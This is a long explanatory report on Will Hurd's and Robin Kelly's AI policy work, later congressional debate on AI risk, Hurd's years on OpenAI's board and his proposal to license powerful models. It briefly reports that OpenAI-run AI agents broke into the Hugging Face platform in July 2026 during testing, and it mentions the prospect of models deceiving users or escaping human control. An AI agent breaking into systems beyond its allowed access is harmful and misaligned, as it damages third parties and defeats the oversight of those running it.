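That paper, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020), discussed a danger that "Rise of the Machines" had left out. Competition with China and Russia could push countries to deploy "untested and poorly understood systems", which might cause accidents or escalate a conflict that nobody intended. The paper recommended talks on AI safety with Chinese and Russian experts, crisis communications in case a system did something its owners had not meant it to, and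 a Pentagon study of when soldiers trust machines too much or too little.

Hurd introduced the strategy on September 16, 2020 as House Concurrent Resolution 116, according to Ripon Advance's *Hurd pushes for national AI strategy*. A concurrent resolution needs the agreement of both chambers, and Hurd was about to retire. On December 8 the House instead adopted House Resolution 1250, which did not need the Senate's agreement. The Congressional Record shows that six committees gave up their right to consider it first and no member objected, so there was no roll call.

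The resolution is non-binding, and MeriTalk's *National AI Strategy Bill Clears the House* counted 78 actions in it. It names five principles for a national strategy:

- global leadership
- a prepared workforce
- national security
- effective research and development
- ethics, reduced bias, fairness and privacy

Much of this repeats the white paper, including the advice to look for gaps in existing law before writing new rules. Other parts show that Hurd and Kelly had learned something since 2018. The House asked the government to find out whether its retraining programs worked. It wanted agencies to have policies for identifying the data used to train their algorithms, much as Isbell had requested. It also called export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment an important tool, despite Clark's 2018 doubts about them.

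Hurd next wanted to turn "those 80-plus recommendations" into separate bills, which would be easier to pass. He also hoped for an AI version of the scorecard that had embarrassed agencies into managing technology better. According to FedScoop's *National AI strategy resolution could pass during lame duck session* (2020), he preferred to give every relevant agency and committee a part rather than create a "Department of AI". But he left Congress a few weeks after the resolution passed.

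### Whose ideas were they?

The National AI Initiative Act became law on January 1, 2021, less than a month after Hurd and Kelly's resolution passed. The Act set up a White House office for AI and an advisory committee, and it directed NIST to write its framework. It began as a separate bill by Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat, and Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican, according to AI Law Wiki's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*. They introduced it in March 2020, six months before Hurd presented his resolution. Negotiators then put it into the annual defense bill, and the House approved the final text of that bill on December 8, the same day it adopted the resolution.

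Donnellan noted in *A National Artificial Intelligence Strategy is Key to U.S. Leadership* that Lucas also cosponsored the Hurd–Kelly resolution. The two efforts may well have influenced each other through unrecorded conversations.

Some later documents explicitly credit the white paper. The resolution cites it and quotes its conclusion that the country cannot keep its lead without political leadership. The stated aim of the national security paper is to advance the work Hurd and Kelly did in 2018. But Hurd and Kelly helped produce both documents, so the citations are better evidence that they continued their own work than that the white paper influenced others.

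Most of the ideas were also older than the white paper. The Obama administration's research plan of October 2016 had already called for long-term investment in AI research, shared public datasets, standards and benchmarks, and a better understanding of the workforce that AI research needed. Hurd and Kelly never hid this, and their resolution lists the plan among the government's achievements. Trump's executive order of February 2019, issued less than five months after the white paper, also covered research, data, standards and training, but it doesn't mention the paper. Its drafters could have taken these ideas from the 2016 plan, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Hurd and Kelly influenced the order.

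### Kelly without Hurd

Kelly celebrated the resolution in a one-minute speech on the House floor, printed in the Congressional Record's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2020). She said the resolution was "born out of those hearings" and praised Hurd as her "close IT partner for the past 6 years". She also called their 2018 session the first congressional hearing on AI, but a Senate subcommittee chaired by Ted Cruz had held one in November 2016.

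She asked for investment in the workforce, research, national security and oversight agencies. Jobs were still among her themes, but she didn't mention bias or privacy, which the resolution covered at length. She had only a minute to speak, so the omission is weak evidence that she had changed her mind.

Kelly's most concrete achievement with Hurd in those years was the Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act, which Trump signed four days before the House adopted the AI resolution. The act has more force than anything in the AI resolution. It requires NIST to set minimum security standards for the internet-connected devices that agencies buy, and it generally bars agencies from buying devices that would keep them from meeting those standards.

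After Hurd left the House in January 2021, other members took the lead on AI there. In May 2025 Kelly voted against a Republican budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but so did every other House Democrat, and the bill was mainly about taxes and spending. The Senate later removed the AI provision. Kelly seems to have made no statement on AI since 2020 as substantial as those she made with Hurd, so it is hard to tell whether she now worries about the risks of more powerful systems as well as about bias.

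### From decades away to *The Matrix*

In 2018 Hurd joked about colleagues who thought of AI as a murderous computer from a film. On June 25, 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat who had served on Hurd's subcommittee, played a clip from *The Matrix* at a hearing on competition with China. He told members they had just watched the last of humankind fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, hearing transcript, 2025).

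Krishnamoorthi said that AI, American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it is safe". He was working on a bill that would require general AI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. No witness had gone that far in oral testimony in 2018. His argument was a little muddled, because much of his warning was about AI under the Chinese government's control, while the film is about machines that nobody controls.

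Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, distinguished a race with China for commercial and military advantage from a race toward superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time". He wanted a classified program to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Clark testified again, now as a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Samuel Hammond, an economist, later told the House Oversight Committee that Clark had recently testified that transformative AI could arrive by the end of 2026 or early 2027. In 2018, Lyons had expected much less advanced AI to take decades.

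Hammond was speaking in September 2025 to the successor to Hurd's subcommittee. Its chair, Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, noted that experts disagreed about whether general AI was a few years or decades away. The ranking member, Shontel Brown of Ohio, talked mostly about retraining and the Black workers whose jobs automation threatened most, older concerns that Kelly might also have raised.

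Worries about human survival were more prominent at a roundtable on April 16, 2026. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he didn't think AI would kill us, but he wanted serious government funding for safety research. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to set sensible limits in time. Others raised more immediate problems, such as federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots. This account comes from *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report republished by Rep. Dave Min.

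The report doesn't name the Oversight subcommittee that held the event. It was probably the one on economic growth, energy policy and regulatory affairs, since its chair, Eric Burlison of Missouri, opened the meeting and Frost was the ranking Democrat. If so, the subject Hurd once handled was also being taken up outside the subcommittee that inherited it.

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, ten House members wrote to House leaders asking for urgent legislation before "true catastrophes occur", according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Don Beyer and Brian Fitzpatrick, who had cosponsored the 2020 resolution, signed the letter, but Kelly did not. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had already introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would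 require developers of the most powerful systems to disclose risks, undergo independent safety reviews and report dangerous incidents to the government.

Members of Congress had become more willing to regulate AI, but McDaniel warned in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) that regulation might take a while. Later that month, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

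## What did Hurd do at OpenAI, and how did his view of AI risk change?

Hurd left Congress in January 2021 and joined OpenAI's board four months later. In its May 3 announcement, OpenAI (2021) said it needed expertise in public policy as well as technology to develop general-purpose AI for everyone's benefit. It also cited the national strategy legislation Hurd had coauthored. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said Hurd had a deep understanding of both AI and policy. Hurd's main job at the time was at the investment bank Allen & Company.

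OpenAI's directors had an unusual responsibility to put its mission, to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, ahead of profit, and they could dismiss the chief executive. The company began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, whose returns it capped. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole organization, as McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) explain in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*.

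### Two years on the board

Hurd was a director of OpenAI during the two years in which it became famous. The company finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, but first released ChatGPT that November with an older, weaker model. In January 2023 Microsoft, already an investor, announced a new multibillion-dollar investment, reportedly $10 billion. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March.

Little is public about what Hurd did in board meetings. In a later interview with the Harvard Political Review, *National Cybersecurity, AI, and Congress*, he recalled that people had thought OpenAI's goal was ridiculous, and that even when ChatGPT came out, the company expected only one or two competitors. His recollections may not be fully reliable, because he also said he joined the board in November 2022, about 18 months after he actually did.

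Hurd says he stepped down from OpenAI's board on June 1, 2023 to run for president. He announced his campaign on June 22, and the press reported his exit from the board on July 13. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd* (2023) reports that he was the third director to leave that year. Shivon Zilis, an associate of Elon Musk, had left in March, as had LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who left because of conflicts with his investments.

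These departures reduced the board from nine members to six. Besides Altman and Brockman, the remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, as Nguyen records in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. On November 17, 2023, those four dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. On the nine-member board, they would have needed a fifth vote. If Hurd alone had stayed, the four would still have had a majority of seven, though he might have persuaded one of them not to act.

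### The presidential campaign

While he was still a director, Hurd (2023) published *What Does AI Stand For?*, a beginner's guide, on his website. He defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, almost exactly the definition in OpenAI's charter. He expected it to eliminate many jobs and concentrate wealth, and he called concerns about robots taking over the world "valid". He recommended electing people who understand technology, giving individuals legal ownership of their data, making AI follow existing law and teaching children to code.

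That list did not include a permit. But Hurd updated the guide in January 2024, and it mentions Google's Bard chatbot, which Google had not announced when the guide first appeared. The guide is therefore poor evidence of what he thought before the campaign.

As a candidate, Hurd talked about AI more than his rivals did, mostly as an economic force. In Hurd Campaign's *Will Hurd Announces 2024 Bid for President on CBS Mornings* (2023), he said AI was going to "upend every single industry". When a reporter asked him at a campaign stop in July whether voters shared his concern about AI, he said his job was to discuss what was "actually important" and not just what got people worked up on social media (Valley News, 2023).

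On September 20 Hurd became the first Republican candidate to publish an AI plan, according to Axios' *First AI plan in Republican primary* (2023). His *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* gave more space to competition with China than to safety. He wanted to use AI in the military, in the intelligence agencies and along every mile of the border, and to strictly control exports of sensitive AI technology. But he wrote that powerful AI models should need a permit, as a nuclear power plant or a parking lot does.

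He did not say who would issue it or when a company would need it. Axios described the idea as licensing for the most advanced models, while Nextgov's *GOP presidential hopeful Hurd campaigns on AI policy* (2023) described it as a permit for large language models to operate in certain fields.

Altman had asked the Senate in May 2023 for a new federal agency to license and audit AI models (Fortune, 2025). Hurd was still on OpenAI's board then, so he may have got the idea there, although many people in Washington were discussing licenses that summer. Hurd never qualified for a debate and ended his campaign on October 9.

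### "Freaked out by a briefing"

Hurd gave his fullest account of AI risk in an essay for Politico Magazine in January 2024. According to The Hill's *Hurd says he was ‘freaked out’ by briefing while on OpenAI board*, he wrote that he had been "freaked out by a briefing" at OpenAI, which had happened only once before in his more than two decades of national security work. The briefing was about the system that became GPT-4, which Hurd considered the first step toward AGI. He thought AGI could help with climate change and medicine, but that if nobody restrained it, the consequences could be "as impactful and irreversible as those of nuclear war". He also asked how to prevent an "extinction-level event".

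This was a big change from the white paper, which had left out general AI. Hurd attributed his alarm to what he saw at OpenAI, but he did not say when the briefing took place or what GPT-4 did in it. Millions of people have since used GPT-4 without disaster, so his fear makes sense only if it was about later systems.

He wrote that OpenAI's engineers could demonstrate future advances "with mathematical certainty" at every board meeting. He was probably referring to scaling laws, which relate a model's errors to the amount of computing used to train it. OpenAI fitted a curve of the form

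*L* = *aC*^*b* + *c*

to small models, where *C* is the computing, *L* measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, and *b* is negative, so that errors fall as computing rises. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's error from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing. That is impressive, but it is a pattern in past measurements and could stop holding. Nor does a better score at predicting text tell anyone in advance whether a model will be able to write malware or deceive its users.

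Hurd also claimed that a "supermajority" of the board's conversations during his term were about safety and alignment. He called Altman's dismissal a "debacle" and asked whether four people should be able to ruin a company worth $90 billion. He wrote that nobody really knew why they had dismissed Altman. He concluded that control of AGI was too important to leave to "the whims of a few people".

The first of his three proposals was to hold AI to existing law, with no exemptions for developers. If a bank uses AI, both the bank and the company that built the system should answer for breaches of banking law. Hurd thought Congress and the courts were wrong to spare software makers from strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for the harm a defective product does even if it wasn't careless. To show the cost, he wrote that Americans would lose $10.5 trillion to cybercrime in 2025, about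 a third of the US economy, but that figure is a forecast for the whole world by Cybersecurity Ventures, a research firm.

The second proposal was to pay creators when AI-generated content draws on their work. Hurd limited this to uses beyond "fair use", the rule that allows some copying without permission. The proposal therefore did not settle the main dispute, which was whether training an AI on a book is fair use. AI companies and authors were already arguing about that in court.

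The third was the permit, which Hurd had proposed two months before Altman's dismissal, so it was not a response to the crisis at OpenAI. The essay was the first place he assigned the job to NIST.

### Was the board as well informed as Hurd thought?

Toner and McCauley gave a much less reassuring account of the same board. McCauley joined the board in November 2018, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), and Toner joined in 2021, so both served with Hurd. In an interview reported by Fortune (2024), Toner said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said. She also said he had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

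That same month the two women wrote in *The Economist* that they stood by the dismissal, according to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). The Decoder reported that they accused Altman of encouraging a "toxic culture of lying".

Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, and Larry Summers, another new director, rejected their account. The two had hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to Taylor and Summers, the firm found that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They also said OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months.

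That explains why the launch might have seemed too minor to mention, but it doesn't contradict Toner, because Taylor and Summers did not say anyone had told the board. The findings they quoted also don't address her main charge, that Altman had been dishonest with his directors. According to OpenAI's summary of the investigation, the old board acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report with the summary.

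Toner repeated the ChatGPT claim in a deposition played to a jury in May 2026, according to the Daily Journal. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, had sued the company for abandoning its nonprofit mission. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed his claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The case was about OpenAI's turn toward making money, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled the board.

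Hurd is the only source for his claim about the board's conversations and for his account of the briefing. Toner's claim about ChatGPT is better supported, because she made it under oath and the company's reply did not deny it. All five people had reasons to favor their own version. Hurd has described Altman as a friend, Toner and McCauley were defending their decision, and Taylor and Summers were defending the company they now oversaw.

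Hurd and Toner could both be right, because directors can spend most of their meetings on safety and still not know how well the company's safety processes work. If Toner is right about those processes, the time spent on safety that impressed Hurd is weak evidence of good oversight. Like Hurd, Toner and McCauley concluded that AI companies could not govern themselves, and even the new board told them that AI needed effective regulation.

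### How would a permit work?

In 2018 Hurd and Kelly wanted an agreed standard for measuring safety before any new regulation. Hurd later wrote that the permit would ensure AI met "agreed upon standards", but he no longer required those standards to exist before regulation. His proposal to apply existing law came directly from the white paper.

Under Hurd's plan, the White House would first define "really powerful AI". He suggested considering how independently a system acts and makes decisions, especially where people's rights, safety or privacy are at stake, as well as how much sensitive data it handles and how easily people could turn it to harmful uses. Any organization that made such a model would have to apply to NIST before releasing it publicly. He thought President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the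 government, was far too weak.

Hurd later told the Harvard Political Review that a company should need a permit to introduce AI into society but not to train it, and that the process should be quick.

He left a lot for Congress to settle. NIST has no general power to keep a product off the market, so Congress would have to pass a law giving it that power. The law would need to specify what NIST tests, how long the tests may take, whether a company can appeal, and whether it must apply again after changing a model. Testers would probably start by testing for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, and then check whether users can get around the safeguards.

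The hardest question is what NIST should do when the tests are inconclusive. If testers fail to get a model to do something dangerous, the model may be harmless, or they may not have found the right instructions. Hurd did not choose between a law that makes the developer prove its model safe, roughly as a drug company must, and one that makes NIST prove the model dangerous. The first could lead NIST to refuse almost every powerful model, because nobody yet knows how to prove one safe, while under the second it might have to approve nearly all of them.

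Requiring a permit at release would also not cover dangers inside the company. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened while OpenAI was testing its agents, so a rule about public releases would not have applied to it.

### Objections

The cost of a permit would fall most heavily on small developers. Suppose an application costs $2 million. A company that spends $500 million on a model would hardly notice, but for one that spends $4 million, it would raise the budget by half. The usual solution is to require permits only for the most capable models, which few small companies can afford to build, but Hurd's definition could include a small company whose modest system handles medical records. The government could also lower the cost by doing the testing for free.

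Open models are harder to fit into a permit system. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model privately. Revoking a permit after that would be useless, so NIST would have to judge every open model as if its safeguards were already gone. A strict regulator might ban many models that researchers and small companies rely on. Supporters of permits can reply that this is a reason to test open models more carefully, since a mistake is permanent. But an American permit would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing a similar model, so it would reduce the danger much less than it appears to unless other countries adopted the same rule.

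Large companies could also shape the rules to keep competitors out. Altman's support for licensing in 2023 made this suspicion reasonable, and Hurd had just spent two years on the board of Altman's company, OpenAI. Large companies have the staff to help write standards and the money to meet them. But they have not consistently wanted a license. In May 2025, Altman and three other technology executives urged senators to take a hands-off approach, according to *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025). If a permit mainly protected OpenAI from competition, Altman would probably have kept supporting one. Publishing the tests and keeping companies from voting on the standards would reduce the risk further, though NIST would still depend on companies for much of its technical knowledge.

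By 2026 the government was moving toward testing AI models before release, but it had no power to block a release. NIST's AI center agreed with Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind to test their models before deployment, according to press coverage collected by Encode, an advocacy group. Companies take part voluntarily. People compared the idea of mandatory approval to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, and the libertarian magazine Reason responded with *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*.

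Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further than Hurd in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also outlined a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Hurd's permit would come after most of these checks, when a company was ready to release its model.

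### Hurd since 2024

Hurd may not have stayed as alarmed as he sounded in the Politico essay. In the Harvard interview, he compared AGI to nuclear fission, which can supply clean power or destroy the world. But when asked for the most pressing technological threat to the United States, he named quantum computing, because the country wasn't ready to protect its communications and banks from machines that could break their encryption. He also called the people at OpenAI thoughtful and said generative AI might become a commodity, like cloud computing.

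By then he had new business interests in technology. In July 2024 he joined the board of Personal AI, which makes "digital twins" of experts, AI models trained to answer as a particular lawyer or doctor might. The company said his experience would help it expand in regulated industries (Personal AI, 2024). Its emphasis on privacy and data ownership matches what he had recommended on his website. But its models handle sensitive information, so it might need a permit under the definition in his essay, and his interest in the company would, if anything, give him a reason to drop the permit proposal.

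In October 2024 he became chief strategy officer of CHAOS Industries, a startup that makes radar to detect drones, missiles and aircraft, according to Bloomberg Government's *CIA-Vet-Turned-Congressman Joins Lonsdale-Backed Defense Startup* (2024). He first proposed the permit in 2023, so neither job can explain why he did so.

The CHAOS job is more directly relevant to what he has said since. In September 2025 he argued that the government's yearly budget cycle made long-term defense planning impossible and helped China compete, according to TBPN Digest's *Former CIA spy master and congressman Will Hurd on CHAOS Industries' radar* (2025). His employer sells to the military and would benefit from steadier budgets, though he may well be right. The same article reported that CHAOS was getting $2 million from the Air Force and $10 million through a House defense spending bill to install its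 radar at a base in Florida.

Hurd seems to have said little in public about the risks of AGI in 2025 or 2026, even as members of Congress began to raise the fears he had described in Politico.
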